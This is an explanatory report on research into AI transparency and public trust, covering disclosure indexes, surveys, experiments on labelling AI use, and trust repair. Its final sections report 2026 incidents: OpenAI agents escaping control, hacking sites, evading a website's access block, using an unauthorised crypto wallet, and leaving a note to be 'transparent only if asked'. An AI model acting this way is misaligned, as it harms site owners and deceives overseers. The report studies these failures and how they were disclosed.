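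Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of training. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although both still submitted reports. IBM and Writer scored higher under the stricter criteria.

Other writers tend to omit these qualifications when they cite the figure. Stanford HAI reports that transparency declined in 2025, and Smith and colleagues cite the 17-point drop as evidence that companies have not improved. The scores do support the narrower claims that disclosure is low at most of the companies and that a few now withhold things they used to publish.

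### Who knows about the documents

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products, and 56 people who work on AI policy.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
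| Average importance of 13 transparency features (0 to 100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average share who say a feature is available | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |

The three groups consider transparency almost equally important. They differ in how much they believe they are getting, although anyone can open a published model card. Users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Builders were also more likely to say that privacy information was available in the tool they used (80 per cent, compared with 66 per cent of users). Companies usually put that information in privacy policies and settings menus, where people with technical experience are more likely to find it.

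The availability figures exclude people who answered "I don't know", and many people gave that answer for some features. For example, 121 of the 400 respondents did not know whether their tool had been independently audited. If 40 people in a group of 100 say that a feature is available, 20 say it isn't and 40 are unsure, the method gives 67 per cent, or 40 of the 60 who gave a definite answer. The figures for audits and public documentation may therefore make these features look better known than they are.

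People's needs also depend on what they are using the system for. When users were asked which features would be most useful with an answer, 12 per cent chose a statement of what the system should not be used for when the answer was about the location of the magnetic north pole, compared with 44 per cent when it was about the causes of a long headache. A general document published months earlier meets that need poorly, because the person with the headache needs the warning next to the answer.

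The survey measured what information people need and what they believe is available, but not whether disclosure had changed anyone's trust. Smith and colleagues suggest that unmet needs may help explain why public trust in AI is falling, but people who already distrust AI companies may also be quicker to say that information is missing. The survey is more useful for showing which kind of trust is at stake. In a focus group of about 20 users, several people worried about the companies as well as the answers, and one asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

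The percentages don't represent the general public. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 110 through their own professional contacts. They found policymakers mainly through contacts and contacts of contacts, and these policymakers may know more about AI documentation than most officials do. About a third of respondents lived in the United States and another third in South Africa.

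### Reaching the public through experts

Documents that few people read can still affect public trust if journalists, researchers or regulators read them and pass on what they learn. This works only if these readers can find the information and check it.

The information AI companies publish about themselves is harder to find than one might expect. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public sources themselves and also gave the task to an AI agent, a program that can search on its own. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on 13 criteria per company, and the researchers found more on eight. The researchers had designed the criteria and spent weeks searching, so a journalist with only an afternoon would presumably miss much more.

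The companies' test results are even harder for outsiders to check. Only two of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without being very capable. Experts who pass on a company's results are therefore often relying on the company's own account.

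### Business customers, investors and staff

The survey by Smith and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on business customers. The researchers asked the builders to imagine choosing a model for a new chatbot and to pick the three most useful kinds of transparency. At least one feature to do with how the company runs or documents its system, such as training data, audits or a complaints process, was picked by 77 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the question about the north pole. Buyers of AI may therefore care more than users about how a supplier conducts itself. But only 13 per cent picked independent audits and 12 per cent picked public documentation. Everyday explanations of the model's answers were the most popular choice, at 55 per cent.

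Stanford CRFM reports that the four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, possibly because business customers ask for this information. But four companies are a small sample, and IBM's perfect score raises their average a great deal. And one company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a firm focused on business customers.

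Only IBM and Writer disclosed what a model cost to build, which investors might want to know. IBM put the total for one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues argue that outsiders need such figures to work out whether spending on models pays off. They also gave points for publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers, which matters most to staff. But they did not ask investors or employees whether disclosures affected their trust, and neither Smith and colleagues nor Prissé and colleagues studied these groups separately. Mayer and Davis tracked employees' trust in their managers, but they studied a change to staff appraisals unrelated to AI.

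### Do people trust open companies more?

*Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists among the benefits of transparency reporting that it "builds and maintains public trust". The Singapore experiment by Prissé and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking 600 participants to rate invented companies, each described by five statements, one per feature. A company at the lowest level of every feature received an average rating of 2.865. The table shows how much each higher level added.

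| Feature | Middle level | Added | Highest level | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains selectively how its AI works | 0.873 | Explains fully | 1.817 |
| Benevolence | Envisions the benefits of its technology for society | 0.689 | Also uses customers' feedback | 1.524 |
| Standards | Follows national industry standards | 0.473 | Follows international ones | 0.619 |
| Training data | Large amount from public sources | 0.430 | Limited amount designed for the task | 0.021 |
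| Reliability | Works in some complex environments | 0.123 | Works in a variety of them | 0.140 |

Suppose two companies are both at the lowest level for benevolence and training data. The first explains its technology fully but follows only its own internal standards and makes products that work only in standard environments. Its predicted rating is 2.865 + 1.817 = 4.68. The second explains nothing but follows international standards and makes products that work in a variety of complex environments. Its predicted rating is 2.865 + 0.619 + 0.140 = 3.62. The first company would still be ahead, at 3.74, if it explained its technology only selectively. If the second company also had a vision for society and used its customers' feedback, its predicted rating would be 5.15, higher than the first company's 4.68.

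Prissé and colleagues do not state the rating scale, so it is hard to say how large these differences are. The 1.817 points for full explanation would cover 18 per cent of a scale from 0 to 10, or 30 per cent of a scale from 1 to 7. The best possible profile has a predicted rating of 7.4, which fits a ten-point scale better. This is not conclusive, because the researchers used a Tobit model, a method for ratings that bunch at the ends of a scale, and it can predict values beyond the top. Other researchers should be able to identify the scale from the public dataset.

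The second part of the experiment, in which people chose between pairs of companies, mostly agrees with the ratings. When each company had one feature at its highest level, people chose the fully transparent one 72 per cent of the time on average against its four rivals, but only 57.5 per cent of the time against the most benevolent one. When each company had one feature at its lowest level, the results gave less support to the idea that openness matters most. People split almost evenly between a company that explained nothing and one that followed only its own internal standards, so secrecy reduced trust in a company about as much as setting its own rules did.

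The effects of some features also depended on other features. A company that explained itself fully and also used customers' feedback was rated 0.396 higher than the two separate effects would predict, perhaps because people believe a company's statements more when its conduct fits them. The effect of selective explanation was about 0.21 lower for a company whose product worked only in some complex environments. Prissé and colleagues suggest that partial disclosure may look like hiding something. They also write that selective explanation and a large public dataset strengthen each other, but their results show a negative interaction of about 0.21. With five features at three levels, there are 40 possible interactions, and about two would look significant by chance alone. The researchers report eight, and the one between openness and benevolence is among the strongest.

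### What the experiment leaves out

Participants saw only a statement that a company explains its technology, not an actual explanation. In real life, that statement would be the company's own claim. *AI You Can Trust* (2025), a summary from the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, where two of the three researchers work, nevertheless concludes that the act of explaining builds trust, whether or not people understand the explanation. It advises companies to emphasise explanations over performance.

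The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, because it didn't compare explanations people understood with ones they didn't. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected others in society to examine the technology and tell them whether to trust it. If so, people were responding to the chance of outside scrutiny, which a company can offer only if experts can check what it publishes. If the institute is right instead, a company could gain trust by publishing explanations that nobody can follow, and that trust would be badly calibrated.

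The weak effect of reliability doesn't show that people forgive an open company for a bad product, because no profile described a product that gave wrong answers or broke down. Even at the lowest level of reliability, the company's technology performed its tasks in standard environments. The low ratings for the statements about data are also hard to interpret. The researchers meant "a limited amount of data" designed for the task to signal high quality, and concluded from these ratings that participants did not understand data quality. But a reader could reasonably take "limited" as a drawback.

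Prissé and colleagues tested five of the 12 qualities that an earlier study had drawn from interviews with people in the industry. They left out certification and government regulation because experts told them that these did not yet mean much in practice, and ethical behaviour because they considered it a precondition for anything a company does. Openness came first among the five, but might have ranked lower in a longer list. The companies had no names, products or histories, so the ratings can't show how much openness would help a company that people already like or dislike. The study took place in February 2024, and its participants were 32 years old on average and mostly had a university-level education.

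The comparison with a company that explains nothing may also exaggerate what a real developer could gain. Even the lowest scorers in the Index publish something, and most large developers explain themselves selectively, although Prissé and colleagues describe total silence as the industry's current situation. For a company that already explains itself selectively, moving to full explanation would add 0.94 points, about half the headline effect.

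When pollsters ask people directly, openness seems to matter less. In a survey by the consultancy Caliber, reported in its *What Companies Need to Know About AI's Trust Problem*, 31 per cent said a company's openness about its use of AI did not affect their trust at all, and only 25 per cent said it helped. Caliber asked about companies that use AI, whereas the people in Singapore rated companies that make it. The Singapore experiment is stronger evidence of cause, because it varied openness at random instead of asking people to guess what influences them. But its participants had only five statements to go on, and openness may count for less when people already know a company from its products, prices and the news.

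## Does admitting the use of AI cost trust?

In most experiments, disclosing the use of AI lowers trust. This is a different kind of transparency from the disclosures covered so far, which describe how a system works or how a company built it. For example, a hospital might publish the error rate of its scan-reading software, which describes a system, or add "written with the help of AI" to a letter, which tells patients something that many of them had not suspected.

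Admitting the use of AI is mainly a question for deployers and their staff, because people already know that a company selling a chatbot uses AI. But it also affects developers. If a design studio loses its clients' trust by naming the AI it uses, it has a reason not to mention the developer's product.

### Thirteen experiments

The main evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). In all 13 of its experiments, participants had less trust in people or organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. The tasks ranged from writing and analysis to art, and participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and organisations such as investment funds.

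*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a news release from the university, describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

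A later experiment by the same researchers helps to show how large such percentages are. Disclosure lowered average trust from 2.81 to 2.38, a fall of 15 per cent or 0.46 standard deviations. About 68 per cent of people who saw no disclosure would trust the person more than the average participant who saw one. If answers in the 2025 experiments were similarly spread out, disclosure reduced trust by about as much as explanations increased it in the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis.

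Softer disclosures, which said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, still reduced trust. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. It fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. The researchers could not explain the result by algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to rely on algorithms.

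### Why the admission might lower trust

Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less appropriate for the setting. People expect a professor to read their essays and a manager to choose their colleagues. A professor who has a chatbot grade the essays violates that expectation, even if the grades are fair. People judge legitimacy by whether someone's conduct fits social norms, whereas they judge trustworthiness by that person's ability, integrity and benevolence.

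Three of the 13 experiments tested this account and found that a fall in perceived legitimacy could explain the fall in trust. The same researchers' follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divided legitimacy in AI use into typicality (whether using AI is a normal way to work), commitment (whether the person is putting in effort for those who depend on them) and authenticity (whether the work reflects the person's own judgement).

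In the first study, 130 people answered questions about an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate. The other 76 explained their objections in writing, and ChatGPT scored their answers for each theme. Typicality was the main theme when the question was about common practice, commitment when it was about doing the job properly, and authenticity when it was about being right and sincere. These results are weaker support than they seem, because the questions supplied the themes. For example, someone asked how the acquaintance's conduct departs from common practice will probably write about common practice.

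The second study was an experiment with 94 people, who imagined working in a warehouse and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a loading symbol. The 0.46 standard deviation drop in trust comes from this experiment, but with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. A dismissal is also an unusually personal message, and some participants may have found it callous to draft one with AI.

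The researchers tested the explanation with mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through a third factor from the rest. Disclosure lowered trust by 0.43 points in total. The part running through perceived commitment was −0.63, leaving a direct effect of +0.20. If two directors had seemed equally committed, participants would have trusted the one who disclosed AI use slightly more. This difference may be a small reward for honesty, or it may be due to chance.

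Schilke and Reimann propose that people notice the untypical behaviour first and only then question the person's commitment and authenticity. The data fit this order but cannot establish it, as the researchers acknowledge. They assigned the disclosure at random but only measured the three perceptions. A participant who had already lost trust in the director might have rated him lower on all three as a result.

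### Being found out

Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use. Ober quotes Schilke as calling exposure by a third party, for instance through an AI detector, the worst possible outcome. The advice to organisations is therefore less obvious than the 13 experiments suggest, because staying silent protects trust only if nobody finds out.

Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust by half a point, and being exposed after staying silent lowers it by a full point. Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. If exposure lowers trust by only 0.6 points, silence loses less up to a chance of about 83 per cent. The size of the gap between the two losses therefore matters as much as its direction, and so does how likely the organisation thinks exposure is. A firm that values honesty for its own sake would disclose in either case.

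The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for chatbots and for systems that generate synthetic content, and some employers have their own disclosure rules. Schilke and Reimann warn that, without enforcement, such rules penalise those who obey them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some disputed items carry a credibility warning, people find the unmarked ones more believable. If AI labels work the same way, a publisher that disclosed its use of AI would lose trust, while a competitor that did not would gain some.

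### What newsrooms have found

Studies of news are especially useful because several of them measure trust in the organisation as well as in its product. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, had 1,483 Americans each read one of three AI-written articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Participants who saw a label disclosing the use of AI rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who did not. The difference is a little under 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the dismissal experiment.

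The label did not change how accurate or fair people thought the article was. It lowered trust mostly among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalism works. Toff and Simon had expected some people who distrusted the news to prefer a machine to a journalist, but the label made no difference to that group's trust. An outlet that labels its articles may therefore lose some of its most loyal readers' trust without winning over its critics.

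One addition did help. When the article ended with a list of the news reports behind it, the label had little effect on trust.

*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports research that Trusting News, which advises journalists, did with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms put AI disclosures on their own stories and invited readers to respond. Of those who did, 42 per cent said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30 per cent said it made them more likely to. Readers chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions are probably overrepresented.

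Two controlled tests, with 3,995 and 2,008 people, found milder effects. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly lowered trust in the news organisation. The drops for drafting a story and for summarising one were too small to distinguish from chance, and translation made almost no difference. The gaps between these uses may be mostly noise, since it would be odd for readers to mind transcription more than drafting, and the legitimacy account would predict the opposite.

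The studies disagree about whether a longer disclosure helps. In the larger Trusting News test, confidence in the organisation rose as labels added how the newsroom had used AI, that a human had checked the result, and why. Confidence was still highest with no label or with a label stating that no AI had been used. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found that a detailed notice reduced trust more than a one-line notice did. Participants read four articles without any disclosure, then eight with either a one-line or a detailed one.

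| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of decisions to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust in the outlet was practically the same with a detailed notice as with none. Trust in the articles fell only for lifestyle stories. The clearest drop was in subscriptions, from 17 of 34 decisions to 10 of 36, which is a small sample. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so boredom or practice could explain part of the change. The researchers also excluded six of their 40 participants for missing or not reading a notice, although many real readers would also miss or skip one.

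The detailed notices also listed more uses of AI. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed notice listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional AI use instead of the additional detail. For these reasons, the Trusting News test, which had over a hundred times as many participants, provides better evidence on this point.

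In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants in the smaller study preferred the detailed notice, even though it did not raise their trust. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. But when Trusting News hid its disclosure behind a label that readers had to hover over, only 44 per cent noticed it, compared with more than 80 per cent for a notice beside or below the article.

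The stated reason for using AI matters too. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, showed 1,171 people news with AI-generated images or real photographs. The AI images lowered trust in the news organisation whatever the disclosure said. But people responded better when the organisation said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave no reason. This fits the legitimacy account, but also a simpler one in which people look for signs of benevolence.

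### Labels on the chatbot itself

If the penalty comes from learning that a person handed work to a machine, labeling an obvious machine should have little effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers preregistered the experiment, which means they published their plan in advance. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

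One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. That banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. A third gave the same warning and added that this tendency to agree had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. Compared with no label, the warnings did not reliably change how sure participants were that they had been in the right in their conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

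Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to treat any benefit below 0.15 standard deviations as too small to matter. On how right people felt they were, the results for the explicit warnings are compatible with benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. Even so, the study weakens the case for laws that rely on warnings, several of which legislators have proposed, because a company could display a candid warning, lose a little trust, and go on influencing its users as before.

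### When losing trust is the right response

The chatbot in that experiment was built to flatter, so people who trusted it less were judging it more accurately. The same may be true of some people who lose trust in a professor or a designer. A client who pays for original drawings and learns that software produced them has received less effort than expected. Schilke and Reimann treat effort as a credible signal of commitment because it is demanding and visible. It is reasonable for the client to trust the designer less when that signal is missing, and a disclosure that leads to this is working as it should.

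In the news experiment by Toff and Simon, people trusted the outlet less but did not find its article any less accurate. This may be rational, because the accuracy question was about one article and the trust question was about its publisher. A reader can find no fault with one story and still expect an outlet that relies on AI to make mistakes in others. About 40 per cent of participants thought AI wrote news worse than humans do, and only 11 per cent thought it did better. The source list may have helped because it let readers check the work, much as links to sources helped people judge a chatbot's answers in the study by Kim and colleagues.

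Some of the penalty is harder to defend. Admitting to AI proofreading still lowered trust, even though proofreading takes little away from an author's judgement. Altay and Gilardi, as described by Prajod and colleagues, found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They attributed this to readers assuming that no human had been involved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy, but had limited effects beyond that.

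A study described in The Debrief's *AI-generated content* comes closest to testing whether AI labels help people judge what to trust, because it varied whether the labelled material was true. The researchers asked 433 people to rate health posts, with or without a notice that AI had generated the text. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. Most of the other experiments cannot show whether labels improve people's judgement, because they varied the label but not the quality of the work.

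### Whether the penalty will fade

Schilke and Reimann expect that the trust penalty for admitting AI use may fade as AI use becomes routine. If people question someone's commitment only after noticing something unusual, routine AI use will not prompt the question. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that gives this some support. Participants read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and trusted those presented as AI-written less only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If this holds elsewhere, the penalty could disappear once nearly everyone uses AI but remain strong until then, while a label still sets some people apart.

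Evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI themselves respond better when others disclose using it. In the survey by Trusting News, more than 40 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly said the disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. But 31 per cent of respondents under 35, who used AI more than older people did, said the disclosure made them much less likely to trust the story, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 55 or over. In the 13 experiments of 2025, people who used AI still, in many cases, trusted others less for disclosing that they used it.

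Comparing countries might help, since AI is more widespread in some than in others. But the experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) used American, Dutch and British samples, and none tested people in Denmark, where AI use is already common.

The little evidence on how disclosure changes people's behaviour outside the laboratory concerns advertising. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, Patil and Rice (2026) combined data from Meta with experiments. They found that disclosing AI reduced the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points, because people took the advertisement to be low-effort and the product to be poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised efficient machines, as the legitimacy account predicts. But people may also ignore an advertisement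 because they find it dull, so the drop does not directly measure trust in the brand.

The larger gap is that none of these studies followed the same people for months as they dealt with an organisation that regularly disclosed its use of AI. Participants in the 2026 dismissal experiment were judging a stranger and had little information besides the disclosure. A client who has worked with a designer for years can judge the drawings, and may care much less about the disclosure.

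## Transparency while a system is in use

A model card describes a system around the time its developer releases it. Afterwards the developer may retrain the system, find new faults in it, or learn that it has done something nobody wanted. Disclosing these events could show that the company is honest, but it also gives people bad news. Much of the research on how trust recovers after a failure concerns robots, so it applies only loosely to companies.

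### What "dynamic transparency" means

"Dynamic transparency", or disclosure that continues while a system is in use, has no settled definition, and writers often use other terms for it. HIIG's *The AI Transparency Cycle* (2023), a post by two staff members of a Berlin internet research institute, calls transparency "a constant process". It describes developing a system, checking it, intervening when it goes wrong and educating people about it as parallel activities that improve one another. It recommends periodic audits as well as certification before release. It also presents openness as a way to create trust but offers no evidence that it does.

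*Update Opacity* (2026) argues that when a developer changes a system, people who have learned how far to trust it may no longer know how to interpret its outputs.

"Transparency while a system is in use" could also describe an interface that adjusts how much it explains to suit each user. A chatbot might do this very well while its developer reported none of its failures, so evidence about such interfaces would not show that reporting on a system in use builds trust in its developer.

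### Updates, test results and incidents

Suppose a doctor has learned over a year that a program for reading brain scans often misses small clots, so she checks for those herself. An update makes the program better at finding small clots but worse at reading scans from older machines. If nobody tells her, she will keep relying on what she learned about the old version, and will trust the new one too little on small clots and too much on scans from older machines.

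*Update Opacity* uses a similar medical case, software that helps decide which stroke patients need urgent attention. It recommends telling users about material changes, meaning those that affect how users should interpret or rely on the outputs. The notice should appear at the point of use and suit the reader's role. The doctor needs to know about older scanners, while the hospital's technical staff may need the new test results. Sending everyone a complete list of changes would bury the one that matters to each reader. But a developer that decides alone which changes are material has a reason to leave out changes for the worse.

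Companies can also update their documentation and publish new test results. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI set up a Safety Evaluations Hub with figures on how often its models make things up, how likely they are to produce harmful content and how easily people can get around their safeguards. OpenAI presents the hub as a supplement to system cards, which give results at launch, but promises only to update it "periodically". The results come from tests, so they may miss problems that appear when millions of people use a model in ways the testers did not expect.

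An incident report deals with a particular failure, and a useful one explains what the system did, when the company found out and what it has changed since. Incident reports carry the greatest risk of all these disclosures for the company that publishes them.

### Why reporting a failure can raise or lower trust

An invented example shows how the same report can have opposite effects. Suppose there are 200 AI developers, 100 careful and 100 careless. In a given year, 30 of the careful ones have a serious incident, and 27 of those (90 per cent) report it. Of the careless ones, 60 have a serious incident and 12 (20 per cent) report it.

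The public therefore sees 39 reports, 27 of them from careful developers. Someone who knew these figures would put the chance that a developer was careful at 50 per cent before reading a report from it, and should raise that to 69 per cent (27 of 39) afterwards.

Suppose people wrongly believe that careless developers also report 90 per cent of their incidents. They would expect 54 reports from careless developers and 27 from careful ones, so a report would lower their estimate of the chance that a developer is careful to 33 per cent. The table also shows what they should conclude from silence, and from an incident that the developer hid and an outsider exposed. It assumes that outsiders are equally likely to expose either kind of developer.

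| What people learn | Chance the developer is careful, if people know that careless ones report 20% | Chance the developer is careful, if people believe that careless ones report 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports an incident | 69% | 33% |
| The developer reports nothing | 45% | 61% |
| Someone else exposes an incident | 6% | 33% |

If people know that careless developers hide most of their incidents, a developer benefits from reporting its own, and being exposed for hiding them does great harm. This fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lose the most trust when a third party reveals the use of AI. If people assume that every developer reports its incidents, a developer does better by staying silent, and exposure harms it no more than reporting the incident would have.

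Careless developers in this example have twice as many incidents as careful ones. A report therefore raises trust only if people believe that careless developers report their incidents at less than half the rate of careful ones, which here means below 45 per cent. Few members of the public could have enough information to judge that. They hear about the failures that companies admit but not about most of those that companies hide, so an honest company looks worse than its silent competitors.

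A law that forced every developer to report every incident would also change what a report means. Careful developers would file 30 reports and careless ones 60, so each report would lower the estimated probability that a developer is careful to 33 per cent, while a year without one would raise it to 64 per cent. People would judge developers more accurately than under voluntary reporting, even though each report would reduce trust in the company. Researchers who measured only the average change in trust after a report might conclude that the law had failed.

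In the example, all incidents are equally serious and all reports equally informative. A real report might show that a company ignored several warnings, which would be a good reason to trust the company less, even if it published the report promptly.

### What helps trust recover

Researchers call attempts to win back trust after a failure "trust repair". In studies of robots, the usual methods are apologies, denials, promises and explanations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of all four methods that found mixed results.

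Explanations are among the better-supported forms of transparency. LeMasurier and colleagues, as summarised in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), found that an explanation after a robot's failure could restore trust, and that a detailed one worked better than a generic acknowledgement. The same paper describes other work in which an explanation was more effective when the robot also apologised. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, reports that participants in a study by Pei and colleagues showed less distrust and less physical stress after an apology with an explanation than after one without. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues on systems that had lied, explaining the lie was the only kind of admission that did better than not admitting it. The review nevertheless finds no complete consensus.

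The results on blame are harder to reconcile. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies in which a robot accepted responsibility could improve trust more than denials, and that a denial was sometimes worse than no response. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation study in which Bai and Chen found that trust recovered best when the explanation blamed outside factors and worst when it blamed a lack of integrity. People are right to forgive the robot if an outside factor really was the cause, but if the explanation is an excuse, the robot regains trust it does not deserve.

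Repeated failures weaken every strategy. Esterwood and Robert tested all four across several failures and found that none returned trust to its original level, although the robot's continued mistakes may have left too little time for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. Promises carry an extra risk, because a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response. Trying to fix a mistake may be safer than responding only with words. In one study, people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

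These findings suggest that an AI developer should publish a specific account of a failure, accept blame where it is due, fix the fault and be careful with promises. But the participants were deciding whether to keep working with a machine, often one that had failed in front of them. A developer's statement comes from managers and lawyers, and most people hear it through the news and did not see the event themselves. People may also judge a company's integrity more harshly than a robot's, since a company can choose to hide a failure.

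### OpenAI's published incidents

In 2026 OpenAI had to make that choice repeatedly. In July its models escaped control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported a second episode. They had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the posts for weeks. The day after the researchers' report appeared, the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

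OpenAI published its incident disclosure framework on 17 September with six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases.

By mid-October, OpenAI's list of incidents had grown to 19, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of them dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public. All four of that week's additions dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

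One of those four, which OpenAI marked as critical, involved a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. After the site blocked its first request, the model got around the controls. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. Another AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. OpenAI reported that it had since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. In another case, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

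By the standards of the robot studies, these reports are fairly good. They list corrections and give details, some of them embarrassing. One report from September quotes a model's note instructing its future self to "be transparent only if asked", which a company trying only to look good would probably have left out. However, OpenAI did not name the government website, and it said only that one kind of deceptive note occurred "many" times.

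The total of 19 is weak evidence of how safe OpenAI's models are. Parekh (2026), citing Axios in the newsletter *AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in late September. Readers would need to know how OpenAI chose its 19 cases, how many runs it searched and how good the search was. Without this information, a company that looks harder for failures will appear to have more of them. Several of the failures occurred during training or testing, so they are more direct evidence about how OpenAI controls its models than about the products customers use.

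### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
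|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly and announces a task force | 102 |
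| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, which reflects on its ability to monitor its systems. It then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency, which reflects more on its integrity, although its staff may have spent some of that time checking the facts. Even then, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

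The government was slow as well. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Early publication would have informed the public but might have damaged the government's trust in the company, so a company may not be able to satisfy every stakeholder with one disclosure.

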